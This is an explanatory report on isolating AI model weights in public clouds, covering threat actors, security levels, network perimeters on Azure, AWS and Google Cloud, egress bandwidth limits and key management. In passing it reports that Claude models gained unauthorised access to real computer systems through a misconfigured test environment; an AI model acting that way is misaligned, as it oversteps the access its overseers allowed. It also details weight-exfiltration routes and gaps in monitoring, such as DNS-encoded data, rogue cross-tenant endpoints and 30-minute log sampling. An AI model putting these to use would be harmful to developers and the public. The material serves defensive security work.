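# Isolating AI Model Weights in a Public Cloud: Network Segments, Keys and Trust in the Provider

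## Who can reach model weights stored in a public cloud

A public cloud consists of computers, storage and networks that a provider runs in its own data centres and rents to many customers. AI developers use the three major providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, both to train models and to serve them to the public. These developers therefore keep their model weights, their most valuable files, on another company's machines. A developer can use network rules, encryption keys and access permissions to separate the part of its cloud estate that stores or loads the weights, called the weight-holding segment, from the rest of its network. The provider's own systems enforce nearly all of these controls, so how well they protect the weights depends on who the attacker is and where in the cloud the attack begins.

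### Weights and checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. During training and at its end, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which are usually split into many files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits cuts that to 500 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under seven minutes.

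A copy of the weights is enough for a thief because nearly all the cost of a model lies in making them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and the research. The thief still needs computing power for inference (running the finished model), which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The developer can't monitor what the stolen copy does or cut off anyone using it. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, that the thief can also train away the model's safety behaviour.

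A copy of the weights can be useful even if it is imperfect. RAND notes that four-bit versions perform decently, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the sub-networks work on each input. One per cent of the weights is probably of little use, though RAND says the field is young and this assessment may change.

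Encryption protects a checkpoint while it is on a disk or crossing a network, but on ordinary hardware it does not protect a running model. Inference consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, and the processor needs the actual values to do this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is not yet mature enough for inference at the scale and speed required. So wherever a model runs, some machine holds its weights in readable form.

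### How a cloud divides access

Each customer of a cloud is a tenant, with its own accounts, networks and data, separated from other customers mostly by software. Within a tenancy, a checkpoint can be acted on through the data plane or the control plane. The data plane is the path for reading and writing stored data and running programs. A server uses it to open a weight file. The control plane consists of the interfaces and services that create, change, copy and delete cloud resources and set who may use them. An administrator who has never opened a weight file can use the control plane to give themselves permission to open it, or to copy the disk that holds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that a control plane typically remains even where a provider has restricted its staff's access to the data plane.

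Much of a cloud consists of managed services, such as databases, which the provider runs for many tenants on shared machines. A customer who uses one does not have to operate it but gives up some control. Each managed service the customer adds can enlarge the trusted base, meaning every component and person whose failure or betrayal would be enough to expose the weights.

### One checkpoint, from storage to accelerator

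A developer who wants to run a finished model on rented machines usually starts with the checkpoint in object storage, a managed service that stores files by name and delivers them over the network. The service normally protects what it writes to disk with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key in a key service encrypts the data key. Someone who steals a drive therefore can't read the files on it. But when an authorised request arrives, the storage service obtains the data key, decrypts the file and sends it to the requester.

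At this stage, the storage software and any program with read permission in the developer's tenancy handle the unencrypted weights. The people who can read them are engineers with the same permission, administrators who can grant it, and any provider staff who can change the storage software or act under its identity. The provider's identity system is also part of the trusted base because it decides whose requests are authorised, even though it never handles the file. If the developer encrypts the files before uploading them, the storage service can no longer read the weights, but the developer must protect the key wherever it is kept.

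The weights next go to a virtual machine, one of several that a program called a hypervisor runs on a single physical server. Each behaves like a separate computer. The virtual machine fetches the checkpoint, often keeps a copy on an attached disk, and loads the weights into main memory in plain form. Its operating system, the model-serving program, any library that program loads, and any engineer with full administrative rights on the machine can then read them. Providers sometimes install management programs, called agents, inside customers' machines, and an agent with enough privilege can also read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving agents out as one way to restrict access by the provider's staff.

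The hypervisor and other host software manage the virtual machine's memory. On ordinary hardware, they can read that memory, and so can provider staff who can run code on the host. Someone with the right control-plane permission can also take a snapshot of the virtual machine's disk and attach the copy to their own machine, without logging in to the original machine.

Finally the processor passes the weights to the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and each accelerator keeps its share in its own memory. The serving program, the driver and the chip's firmware all handle the weights at this stage. Debugging features such as memory dumps can also be used to read them unless the hardware disables those features. Large models run across many accelerators joined by fast links, and a technician at the rack could in principle tap the links or probe the memory.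 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks.

Trusted execution environments reduce this exposure. They are processor modes that encrypt a workload's memory and keep the host's software from reading it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing, the use of such environments, fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The ranking shows what these experts think is worth building, not how well current products work.

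### Who might try

Six kinds of adversary differ in where along this path they start:

- An outsider with stolen customer credentials can do whatever the stolen account can do. With an engineer's login that may mean reading one storage location; with an administrator's, rewriting the permissions on all of them.
- The customer's own administrator has those powers legitimately, so the obstacles are rules requiring a second person's approval and logs that he cannot erase.
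- Another tenant has no rights over the developer's resources at all. To get any, he needs a cross-tenant flaw, a fault in the provider's systems that lets one customer reach another's data or resources.
- Provider staff working remotely may have support tools, the ability to deploy software to hosts, or control over the services that handle keys and identities. Their ability to reach a customer's machines, memory or data is called operator access.
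- Provider staff with physical access can remove drives, attach probes and tamper with equipment. Encryption defeats the simplest of these thefts, but not necessarily an attack on a running machine.
- A state can take any of the other five positions, by hacking, bribery, or placing its own people in a job. It may also have legal power over the provider. The US CLOUD Act, for instance, lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad.

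Bribery deserves more weight than its place in that list suggests. RAND asked security experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with each of 38 attack methods against an average technology company with only basic defences. For bribes and insider cooperation, the estimate was above 80 per cent for the most capable state operations, and between 60 and 80 per cent for the strongest criminal syndicates and industrial spies. Success meant getting materially closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The estimates are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about human and physical attacks than about ordinary hacking. The estimates also describe companies in general, so they don't measure how corruptible a cloud provider's staff are.

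### RAND's security levels

RAND grades defences by the attackers they can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL4, weights must be kept in setups that are physically separate from the outside world and have at least a room to themselves, and hardware must limit all outgoing data to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent a year. For a two-terabyte model that is about 25 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though "a more boutique service" might. SL5, which RAND in 2024 considered impossible to achieve, requires either a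 completely isolated network or specialised sealed modules that hold the weights and allow inference and fine-tuning but cannot output the weights themselves.

Later work has extended this scale without replacing it. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues elaborates only SL5 and calls for a network with no external connections, which no ordinary public cloud offers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) sets up a parallel scale for research know-how. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, keeps the original terms. It is harder to establish where companies stand on the scale. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but she said that no company states its level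 publicly.

### Renting machines or handing over the weights

The path described above assumes that the developer rents machines and runs the model itself. The weights are then in the developer's own tenancy, and the developer chooses the network rules, permissions and keys. In what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call inference-as-a-service, the provider instead offers the model through its own interface, and customers such as banks or software companies send their requests there. Their examples are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure's AI services. These services are sold in the same way, but they differ in which company is in charge of the machines.

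For every company whose models it offers through Bedrock, AWS keeps a "Model Deployment Account" in each region where the service is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the model's developer has no access to them. AWS's support answer *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* cites this separation to reassure customers that developers cannot see their prompts. But it also means that the developer cannot itself set the network rules, inspect the permissions or read the logs for the account where its weights are deployed. It depends on Amazon's controls and on whatever the contract between them provides.

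In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models on Azure, who operates inference depends on the model. Microsoft itself operates it for OpenAI's models (InfoQ, 2026). Claude's inference takes place in Azure but Anthropic operates it, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic's setup guide, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, also offers a second option, hosted on Anthropic. Under the Azure option, Azure's infrastructure handles everything from receiving the request to the GPU computation, while under the other, Anthropic's infrastructure does the processing, possibly outside Azure (Tech Wire Asia, 2026).

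Claude on Azure is therefore more like a rented machine than like Bedrock. Anthropic runs the service, but the weights must be in the memory of Azure hardware whenever the model answers, so Microsoft's host software and technicians remain in the trusted base. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic also controls the accounts where the weights are stored, although the companies' statements about who operates inference do not quite establish that. Vertex AI is even less clear, because classifying it as an inference service does not establish who operates a particular outside developer's model there or whose accounts hold its weights.

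RAND's measures for security level 3 (SL3) include a rule that no third-party service has access to the weights. Read strictly, this rule excludes handing them to a service like Bedrock, however well Amazon runs it.

Two questions help compare threats as different as a stolen password, a faulty database service and a dishonest technician. The first is whether the attacker would have obtained usable weights, meaning enough of the model to run it, either unencrypted or together with the key. The second is whether the customer, here the developer, could have prevented this with a setting it controls, such as a network rule, a narrower permission or a different choice of key. If a break-in exposes only chat records, the answer to the first question is no, though the breach may be serious for the people who wrote them. The answer to the second depends heavily on the hosting arrangement, since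 a developer can tighten permissions in its own tenancy but not in an account that belongs to the provider.

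## Building a closed network segment for weights on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud

A developer that runs its own model on rented machines has to use parts the provider supplies, such as accounts, virtual networks, private endpoints and access rules, to build the segment that holds the weights. These parts have different names on the three large clouds, but the design is much the same on each. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one such segment, which was built on Azure for training and holding unreleased models and follows most of the steps below.

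### A reference design

The design starts with a separate administrative container for the weights, which is a subscription on Azure, an account on AWS or a project on Google Cloud. Permissions attach to this container, so an engineer with full rights over the company's website has none over the weights unless someone grants them. The container belongs to a company-wide structure, through which the company can impose rules that the container's administrators cannot change. On AWS, these are mainly service control policies, which limit what any identity in the company's accounts may do, regardless of its local permissions. Azure Policy and Google's organisation policies instead mostly restrict how people may configure resources.

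Inside the container, the developer creates a virtual network, a range of private addresses whose traffic follows only the routes the customer defines. A machine there can open connections to the internet only if the network has a route out and the machine has a public address or shares one through a gateway. The developer leaves all of these out. It then has to test from inside the network that nothing gets out, because a mistake elsewhere can open a path that isn't in the plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a third party's misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. The models' weights didn't leak, but a segment that holds weights could fail in the same way.

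Cutting off the internet also cuts the machines off from object storage and the key service. These managed services run on the provider's machines, outside the virtual network, and normally have public addresses. A private endpoint solves this by giving the service an address inside the network. According to Microsoft, a client in an Azure network can open a connection to the service through the endpoint, but the service cannot open one back. Machines in linked networks, and offices connected by a private line, can use the same endpoint.

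Creating a private endpoint does not close the service's public address. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Private Link deployment* therefore tells customers to disable public access to the storage account once the private path works. It also notes that Azure does not apply a subnet's traffic rules to private endpoints until the customer turns that feature on. Before then, a rule limiting which machines can use the endpoint has no effect.

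Programs look up storage by name, and the public name system would return the public address. The developer sets up a private zone, a list of names valid only inside the network, which returns the private address instead. Microsoft warns that errors in this setup can send traffic over the public internet, although in a segment with no internet route the same error would make the job fail. Microsoft also says that if the developer overrides a zone that is also used for public services, connections to those services may stop resolving. Name lookups can also carry data out. A malicious program can encode a few bytes of a file in each name it looks up, under a domain the attacker owns, and the provider's name server may forward these lookups even when the machine has no other way to reach the internet. The segment's name server should therefore refuse names that are not on an approved list.

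The customer next restricts who can read or write the checkpoint. The serving program needs permission to read it, the training job needs permission to write it, and most employees need neither. Programs can use identities that the cloud assigns to their machines, which avoids leaving passwords in configuration files. The storage rule can also require that requests come from the segment's own network, so that a stolen credential fails anywhere else. However, some of the provider's services act for the customer from the provider's own networks. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* gives the example of CloudFormation, which builds resources from a template. The customer's first request comes from the expected network, but CloudFormation makes the later ones from an AWS network, and a strict rule would block them. The customer must write an exception for each such service it uses.

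Finally, the segment needs one monitored way in and out. Engineers enter through a controlled gateway, requests to the model arrive through another service at the same boundary, and a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. OpenAI's network policy in 2024 denied outgoing traffic by default, and the company used private links wherever Azure offered them to keep the list short. Any listed destination that accepts uploads deserves suspicion. For example, a site where researchers download code may also let a program publish a file. A developer can avoid many such entries by keeping its own copy of approved software packages inside the segment.

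### Perimeters around managed services

Virtual network rules control traffic to and from the customer's machines, but they do not cover everything that happens between managed services. A client with the right permission can use a storage service to copy a file into another bucket (a named container for files). The service may do the copying on its own machines, in which case the file does not pass through the customer's network or firewall.

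Azure and Google Cloud offer a second boundary, drawn around managed services instead of machines. Google's VPC Service Controls let resources inside a service perimeter communicate freely but block communication across it by default. In Google's example, a copy between two buckets succeeds if both are inside the perimeter and fails if one is outside. Customers can open specific paths with ingress and egress rules. Azure's network security perimeter also denies public traffic across the boundary, but only in enforced mode. Resources start in transition mode, in which older firewall settings can still admit connections that the perimeter's rules do not allow. Microsoft warns against leaving storage accounts in that mode because attackers may exploit them. A newer setting, "SecuredByPerimeter", avoids the problem by creating resources with public access already locked, even before they join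 a perimeter.

AWS customers build the equivalent by combining several kinds of policy, each of which covers only part of the perimeter. Service control policies limit what the company's own identities can do, resource control policies limit who can use the company's resources, and endpoint policies limit what can pass through a private endpoint.

On the documentation of Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud, the parts correspond roughly as follows.

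| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate container | Subscription | Account | Project |
| Private path to storage | Private endpoint, through Azure Private Link | Gateway endpoint (an entry in the network's route table) or an AWS PrivateLink endpoint (a private address) | Private Service Connect endpoint, or a restricted address range |
| What the path reaches before the customer narrows it | One named resource, such as one storage account | Any bucket in the same region, including other customers' | A whole group of Google services |
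| Boundary around managed services | Network security perimeter | Service control, resource control and endpoint policies together | VPC Service Controls |
| Rule against copying to an outsider's storage | Azure Policy that denies private endpoints linked to other subscriptions | Endpoint policy that requires the bucket to belong to the company | Perimeter in force, with no egress rule for the destination |
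| Documented gap | Perimeter rules do not apply to private endpoint traffic | Service control policies do not bind some identities that AWS services use | Perimeter does not block outside internet services and may miss some metadata |

### Copying out through a permitted service

The difference in what a private endpoint reaches matters because an attacker can be a customer of the same cloud. Suppose a developer on AWS has removed every internet route and created an endpoint for S3, Amazon's object storage. A researcher then installs a software library that contains malicious code. The code runs inside a job that is allowed to read the checkpoint, so it can read the weights. It then uses login keys for the attacker's own AWS account to upload them through the same endpoint to a bucket the attacker owns. Nothing crosses the public internet, and the firewall records only traffic to the storage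 service that the job uses every day.

The attacker would get usable weights this way, since the storage service decrypts the files for any authorised reader. But the developer could have prevented this with an endpoint policy. On AWS, the policy can use the condition aws:ResourceOrgID to refuse requests for any bucket owned by an organisation other than the one it names. Another condition, aws:PrincipalOrgID, refuses requests from identities outside the organisation, which blocks the attacker's login keys.

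A service control policy alone would not stop this attack. It can forbid the developer's identities from writing to outside buckets, but it does not apply to the attacker's identity, which belongs to a different organisation. AWS describes a combination that does work, in which the endpoint policy admits only the developer's identities and the service control policy restricts those identities to the developer's resources. AWS regards also checking the bucket at the endpoint as defence in depth. This check seems worth having for weights, since some identities that AWS services use fall outside service control policies.

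Machines may need packages or management software from buckets that AWS owns, and the endpoint policy must then list those buckets as exceptions, which weakens the rule. The usual condition also accepts every bucket in the company's organisation, so an attacker could first copy the weights to another team's loosely guarded bucket and take them out from there. A narrower condition, aws:ResourceAccount, can restrict the endpoint to buckets in the account that holds the weights.

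According to AWS, requests to buckets in another region do not travel through the local endpoint, so the endpoint's policy does not apply to them. These requests should fail in a network with no other route, but a proxy server with internet access would let them through. AWS suggests having the proxy block or redirect requests for other regions.

On Google Cloud, an enforced perimeter blocks the upload to an outside bucket by default, but the customer must still choose the right private addresses. Google offers an ordinary private range and a restricted one. The consultancy Xebia warns that the ordinary range also reaches the addresses where any Google customer can run a web application. A program in the segment could send the weights to an application that the attacker had put there. The restricted range serves only products that the perimeter supports. Private Service Connect offers a similar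 choice.

Azure's private endpoints are narrower by default. Each leads to a single resource, so an endpoint for the developer's storage account cannot carry data to the attacker's. An older feature, the service endpoint, lacks this protection because it gives a subnet direct access to a provider service as a whole. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a virtual machine that uses a service endpoint to reach its owner's storage account. A malicious employee sets up a second account, "roguestorageaccount", in a different tenant and configures it to accept traffic from that endpoint. The machine can then send data there. A service endpoint policy naming the permitted account prevents this, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that Azure supports these policies only for storage.

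Private endpoints on Azure leave a different opening, which takes administrative rights to exploit. Microsoft's *Limit cross-tenant private endpoint connections in Azure* describes a rogue administrator who has permission to attach resources to a subnet and create private endpoints. The administrator sets up a storage account in their own tenant, creates an endpoint in the company's network that points to that account, and approves the connection from the other side. Company data can then flow to the account over a private link. Microsoft's remedy is an Azure Policy rule that denies a new endpoint if its subscription differs from that of the service it connects to.

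The administrator can also work in the opposite direction, creating the endpoint in his own tenant, pointing it at the company's storage account and approving the connection on that account. An Azure network security perimeter would not stop him, because private endpoint traffic is exempt from its rules, but he would still need permission to read the files. Microsoft supplies a separate rule that denies approval of such connections. Customers must repeat it for each type of service, and Azure App Service does not support it. With the rule in place, administrators must use command-line tools to approve legitimate connections, because Azure's web portal omits the information that the rule checks.

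None of these policies protects against a fault in the provider's own service that lets another tenant in from the provider's side of the endpoint, as happened with Azure Cosmos DB.

### The customer's own administrators

The rogue administrator in Microsoft's example illustrates a general weakness. Every part of the reference design is a setting in the control plane, which the developer's administrators operate. A malicious administrator, or an attacker who has taken over an administrator's session, can therefore change the rules. The intruder could peer the segment's network, which means linking it directly to another virtual network, and use a machine there to relay data to the internet. They could share a snapshot of a serving machine's disk with an outside account. They could also share a machine image, the template from which the cloud starts new machines, if someone has stored weights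 in it. Or they could add an identity of their own to the storage policy.

The AWS condition on resource ownership doesn't stop an administrator from sharing a snapshot with an outsider, because it checks who owns the snapshot, which is still the company, and not who will receive access. AWS therefore recommends a service control policy that forbids sharing disk snapshots, database snapshots and machine images, with an exception for one privileged role if needed. Log streams require similar treatment, since an administrator can direct them to another account. On Google Cloud, an organisation policy can limit sharing to identities that belong to the company.

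Such deny rules help only if the segment's administrators cannot edit them. Microsoft advises assigning its endpoint rules at the top of the company's structure and granting exemptions below it, so whoever grants exemptions can reopen the gap. Google Cloud perimeters are managed at the organisation level by default, but a company can delegate control of them for particular folders or projects. Delegation saves the central security team work, but for a project that holds weights it would let local administrators control their own boundary. AWS's service control policies do not apply to the organisation's management account, so a company has good reason to use that account only to manage the organisation and to give very few people access.

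Someone with top-level access can still change everything, so developers require a second person's approval. Anthropic described its version in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the tier of its security standards aimed mainly at non-state attackers. An employee who wants access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second party's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. OpenAI described a similar internal service in 2024, called AccessManager, which requires several approvals for access to storage containing weights.

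Requiring approval to read the weights is not enough if one administrator can change the network or the approval system alone. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping its infrastructure settings in code, requiring more than one person to approve new code before it reaches the deployment branch, and enforcing the expected settings whenever anything changes, usually several times a day. This would remove an unauthorised peering link within hours, but it would not recover a snapshot already copied to another account.

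It is uncertain how far such systems can restrain a determined insider. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which includes the administrators in question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a later company document, says the exclusion still applied. It lists ten controls on weights, including two-party approval, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities and rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them.

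The company may be able to use logs to discover what an administrator did, provided that he cannot delete them. Companies usually send copies to a separate account run by different administrators. On Azure, Microsoft advises customers to keep the log destination in the same perimeter as the resources it records. A perimeter can include resources from several subscriptions, so the company can still put the log store in a subscription of its own. Azure has also previewed links between perimeters. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters*, part of a blog series on Azure networking, recommends using these links to deliver logs from one perimeter to another.

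### Bandwidth and the time a theft takes

Limiting the speed of outgoing data helps protect the weights even after other controls have failed, because the files are so large. Copying out the 2-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. A security team would struggle to notice a theft, understand it and cut the connection within half an hour, but would have a reasonable chance over nearly two days.

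Anthropic gave this reasoning when it introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls in May 2025. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief could hardly finish copying out the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much else. Setting any limit also had a more immediate benefit: it forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

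Compression shortens all of these times. An attacker who controls a machine with accelerators can use them to round the weights to four bits before sending them, which leaves 500 gigabytes to move. If a quarter of the weights were enough, as RAND thinks possible for some models, the amount would fall to 125 gigabytes. Lossless compression, which preserves every value exactly, saves much less because most of the bits in a trained weight look random.

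| Total outgoing limit | Full copy, 2 TB | Four-bit copy, 500 GB | A quarter of the four-bit copy, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6 months | 7 weeks | 12 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The last row is RAND's example for SL4, a cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. This is less strict than it looks against the original file, because a thief who would settle for a four-bit copy could take 20 per cent of it each year. A developer should therefore base its limits on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may shrink as compression methods improve.

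The limit must also apply to the segment as a whole. A hundred machines that may each send 100 megabits per second can together send 10 gigabits per second, which cuts the transfer time from 44 hours back to 27 minutes. A thief can also stay below the speed limit for months, so the developer needs to count the total sent to each destination and check whether the work explains it.

Serving a model requires some outgoing traffic, so the limit can't be set below what the service needs. If a token of text takes about four bytes, a service that produces a million tokens per second sends roughly 32 megabits per second before any overhead. A thief who could use all of that capacity could extract the four-bit copy in about 35 hours. A large public service therefore can't rely on a low cap alone, and must also check that outgoing data is text in the expected format going to actual customers. A research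 cluster, by contrast, may need to send little on most days and then have a legitimate reason to move an entire checkpoint.

Monitoring has to detect a theft before the transfer finishes. Microsoft recommends tracking the bytes that pass through each private endpoint, which would reveal a large upload. It also says Azure Monitor samples the perimeter's access logs only every 30 minutes, so a full-speed theft of the 2-terabyte file could begin and end between two samples. Shared snapshots and copies that the storage service makes internally never pass through the customer's network, so only the deny rules and perimeters cover them, not the byte counts or the bandwidth limit.

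### Documented limits and the cost to research

Perimeters do not cover every product. Google Cloud tells customers to run unsupported services in a project outside the perimeter, which may separate part of a team's work from the data it needs. Some AWS services do not yet support resource control policies, and AWS's *Perimeter overview* recommends policies on individual resources in those cases. Some AWS tools, including the notebooks in its SageMaker machine-learning service, can run in networks that AWS owns. To apply the same boundary to these tools, the customer must configure them to use the customer's own network.

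Azure's limits affect the handling of checkpoints more directly. Once a storage account joins a perimeter, Azure blocks every access method except HTTPS. That rules out NFS and SMB, protocols that let machines treat remote storage as an ordinary disk, so a training program that reads files this way would have to change. Azure Backup and automatic replication between storage accounts do not work with perimeters either, so a team that wants spare copies of a months-long training run must make them another way and protect each one. According to Microsoft's overview, adding a perimeter to a log workspace that uses Sentinel, the company's security-monitoring product, also disables the detection rules that trigger the workspace's alerts.

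A perimeter can stop researchers' tools from working. Native, a security vendor, gives two examples from Google Cloud. Cloud Build, which compiles and packages software, runs its worker machines outside the perimeter by default, and Cloud Composer, which schedules data pipelines, loses access to the main public library of Python packages once it is inside. Google's dry-run mode reports what a perimeter would have blocked without blocking it, so a team can find most of these failures in advance. Dry runs work less well for research than for a stable product, because a new experiment may need a package or dataset that nobody has used yet.

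In a 2024 post, OpenAI acknowledged that research sometimes required exceptions to the controls, with other safeguards to compensate, but it did not say how many exceptions it had allowed. Two years later, it tightened the same environments after the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time) and began to expand its security logging.

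Anthropic has experimented with a stricter option, networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it wrote in its public safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, without putting the same effort into physical security. It has not published a figure for that reduction. Anthropic plans to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. This is probably an easier place to start, because running a finished model requires far fewer outside tools and data sources than developing the next one.

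## Who holds the keys to encrypted weights

Network rules and permissions control which requests reach a stored checkpoint. If the checkpoint is encrypted, the storage service can't return a readable file until a key service unlocks it. A developer can leave the controlling key to the provider, manage it inside the provider's key service, or keep it on equipment outside the cloud. The machines that receive the unlocked keys and data determine whether keeping the key outside removes the need to trust the provider, as some customers hope.

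### Envelope encryption of a checkpoint

Suppose a developer stores a 2-terabyte checkpoint in Amazon's S3 as 1,000 files, or shards, of 2 gigabytes each. AWS's key service, KMS, can directly encrypt at most 4 kilobytes at a time, so it can't encrypt the shards. With envelope encryption, KMS handles only the data keys, each a random 256-bit number used to encrypt one shard.

The training job sends a shard to S3 over an encrypted connection. S3 decrypts the shard on arrival, so it briefly holds the weights in plain form. It then requests a data key from KMS. KMS creates one, encrypts a copy under the master key (called wrapping), and returns both the plain key and the wrapped copy. S3 encrypts the shard with the plain key, erases that key from memory as soon as it can, and stores the wrapped copy beside the shard. After 1,000 rounds, the bucket contains 1,000 encrypted shards and 1,000 wrapped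 keys.

To read a shard, a serving machine sends a request to S3. As AWS describes, S3 passes the wrapped data key to KMS, which unwraps it and returns the plain data key. The master key never leaves KMS. S3 then decrypts the shard and sends the weights to the machine, so the first readable copy appears inside S3 before the developer's machine receives it.

To read the shard, a program needs permission to use the master key as well as permission to read the file. An attacker who steals a credential that can read the bucket but can't use the key therefore can't read the weights with it. This separation is slightly weaker for uploads, because when a program sends a file in several parts, as programs often do with large files, AWS requires permission to decrypt as well as to create data keys. A training job that should only write checkpoints may then also have permission to decrypt them, and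 only the storage rules stop it from reading them back.

Loading the whole checkpoint of 1,000 shards normally causes 1,000 unwrap requests, each logged by AWS's key service, KMS. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes a cheaper mode, in which S3 keeps an intermediate key for a limited time and uses it for many files. This can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99 per cent. But while S3 is using that key, later reads don't reach KMS, so KMS neither checks its policy nor logs them. AWS designed the feature for workloads with millions or billions of files. A developer with 1,000 large shards would save little and lose most of KMS's record of who opened them.

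The 1,000 data keys total only 32 kilobytes and would cross a link capped at 25 kilobits per second, RAND's example for SL4, in about ten seconds, so bandwidth limits can't protect them. But a thief would also need the encrypted shards, and S3 decrypts shards before delivering them to customers. Stolen data keys would therefore mainly help someone who can already reach the provider's disks or storage software.

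### Encryption before upload

The developer can instead encrypt each shard before S3 receives it. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* describes a program that does this on the customer's machine. The program encrypts each file with a unique data key, then encrypts that key with another key. S3 still adds its own encryption when it stores the file, but removing that layer reveals only the developer's encrypted file.

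At loading time, the serving machine downloads the encrypted shard, has the data key unwrapped, and decrypts the shard in its own memory. A storage engineer who copies the files, or an attacker who uses a stolen read permission to move them to an outside bucket, cannot read them without the data keys. Encryption does not protect the weights from malicious code inside the serving job, because the job must be able to unwrap the keys.

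The developer must still choose whether to wrap (encrypt) the data keys with KMS or on its own equipment. If KMS wraps them, AWS runs both the storage and the key service, but a fault in the storage service alone no longer exposes the weights. If the developer wraps them on its own equipment, neither service can read the keys. Encrypting the files before upload prevents managed services from working on their contents, and the developer must get keys to every machine that loads the files. Losing those services seems a modest drawback for weights, because few programs other than the developer's own need to open a checkpoint.

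### Four arrangements for the master key

In the simplest arrangement, the provider manages the master key. S3 has encrypted every new upload this way by default since January 2023. The customer has nothing to set up, and S3 decrypts the file for any request with permission to read it. Customers cannot set their own policy for keys that AWS owns or see a log of those keys' use.

A customer-managed key normally stays in the provider's key service too, but the customer writes the policy on who may use it, can read the log of its use, and can disable it. AWS keeps such keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys without revealing them. Customers can also generate a key themselves and import it. They can then delete AWS's copy on demand, whereas a key that AWS generated can be deleted only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. An imported key is still held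 in AWS's HSMs, like any other, while it is usable.

A dedicated HSM serves only one customer. With AWS CloudHSM, the devices are in AWS's data centres, but the customer controls them through a login system independent of AWS. KMS sends them each wrapping or unwrapping request. Azure Managed HSM is Microsoft's single-tenant equivalent.

An external key manager is a key service outside the provider's control that the cloud must call before it can decrypt. According to AWS's *External key stores*, KMS generates the data key, encrypts it with KMS key material, and sends the result to a proxy program that the customer runs. The proxy passes it to the external key manager, which encrypts it again. The external key manager never receives the plaintext data key, and neither side can decrypt it alone. Google's Cloud External Key Manager uses the same two layers of encryption.

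| Arrangement | Location of the master key | Who can get a stored shard decrypted | Documented assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Provider's key systems | The provider, and anyone with permission to read the file | Encryption by default |
| Customer-managed key | HSMs the provider runs for many customers | Identities that the key policy admits, through the provider's storage and key services | At AWS, HSMs validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and a 99.999% availability commitment |
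| Dedicated HSM | The customer's own HSM in the provider's data centre | The same identities, while the HSM accepts requests | For AWS CloudHSM, FIPS 140-2 or 140-3 Level 3, with no availability commitment |
| External key manager | Equipment outside the provider's control | The same identities, while the external manager agrees | Depends on the customer's equipment; AWS makes no availability commitment |

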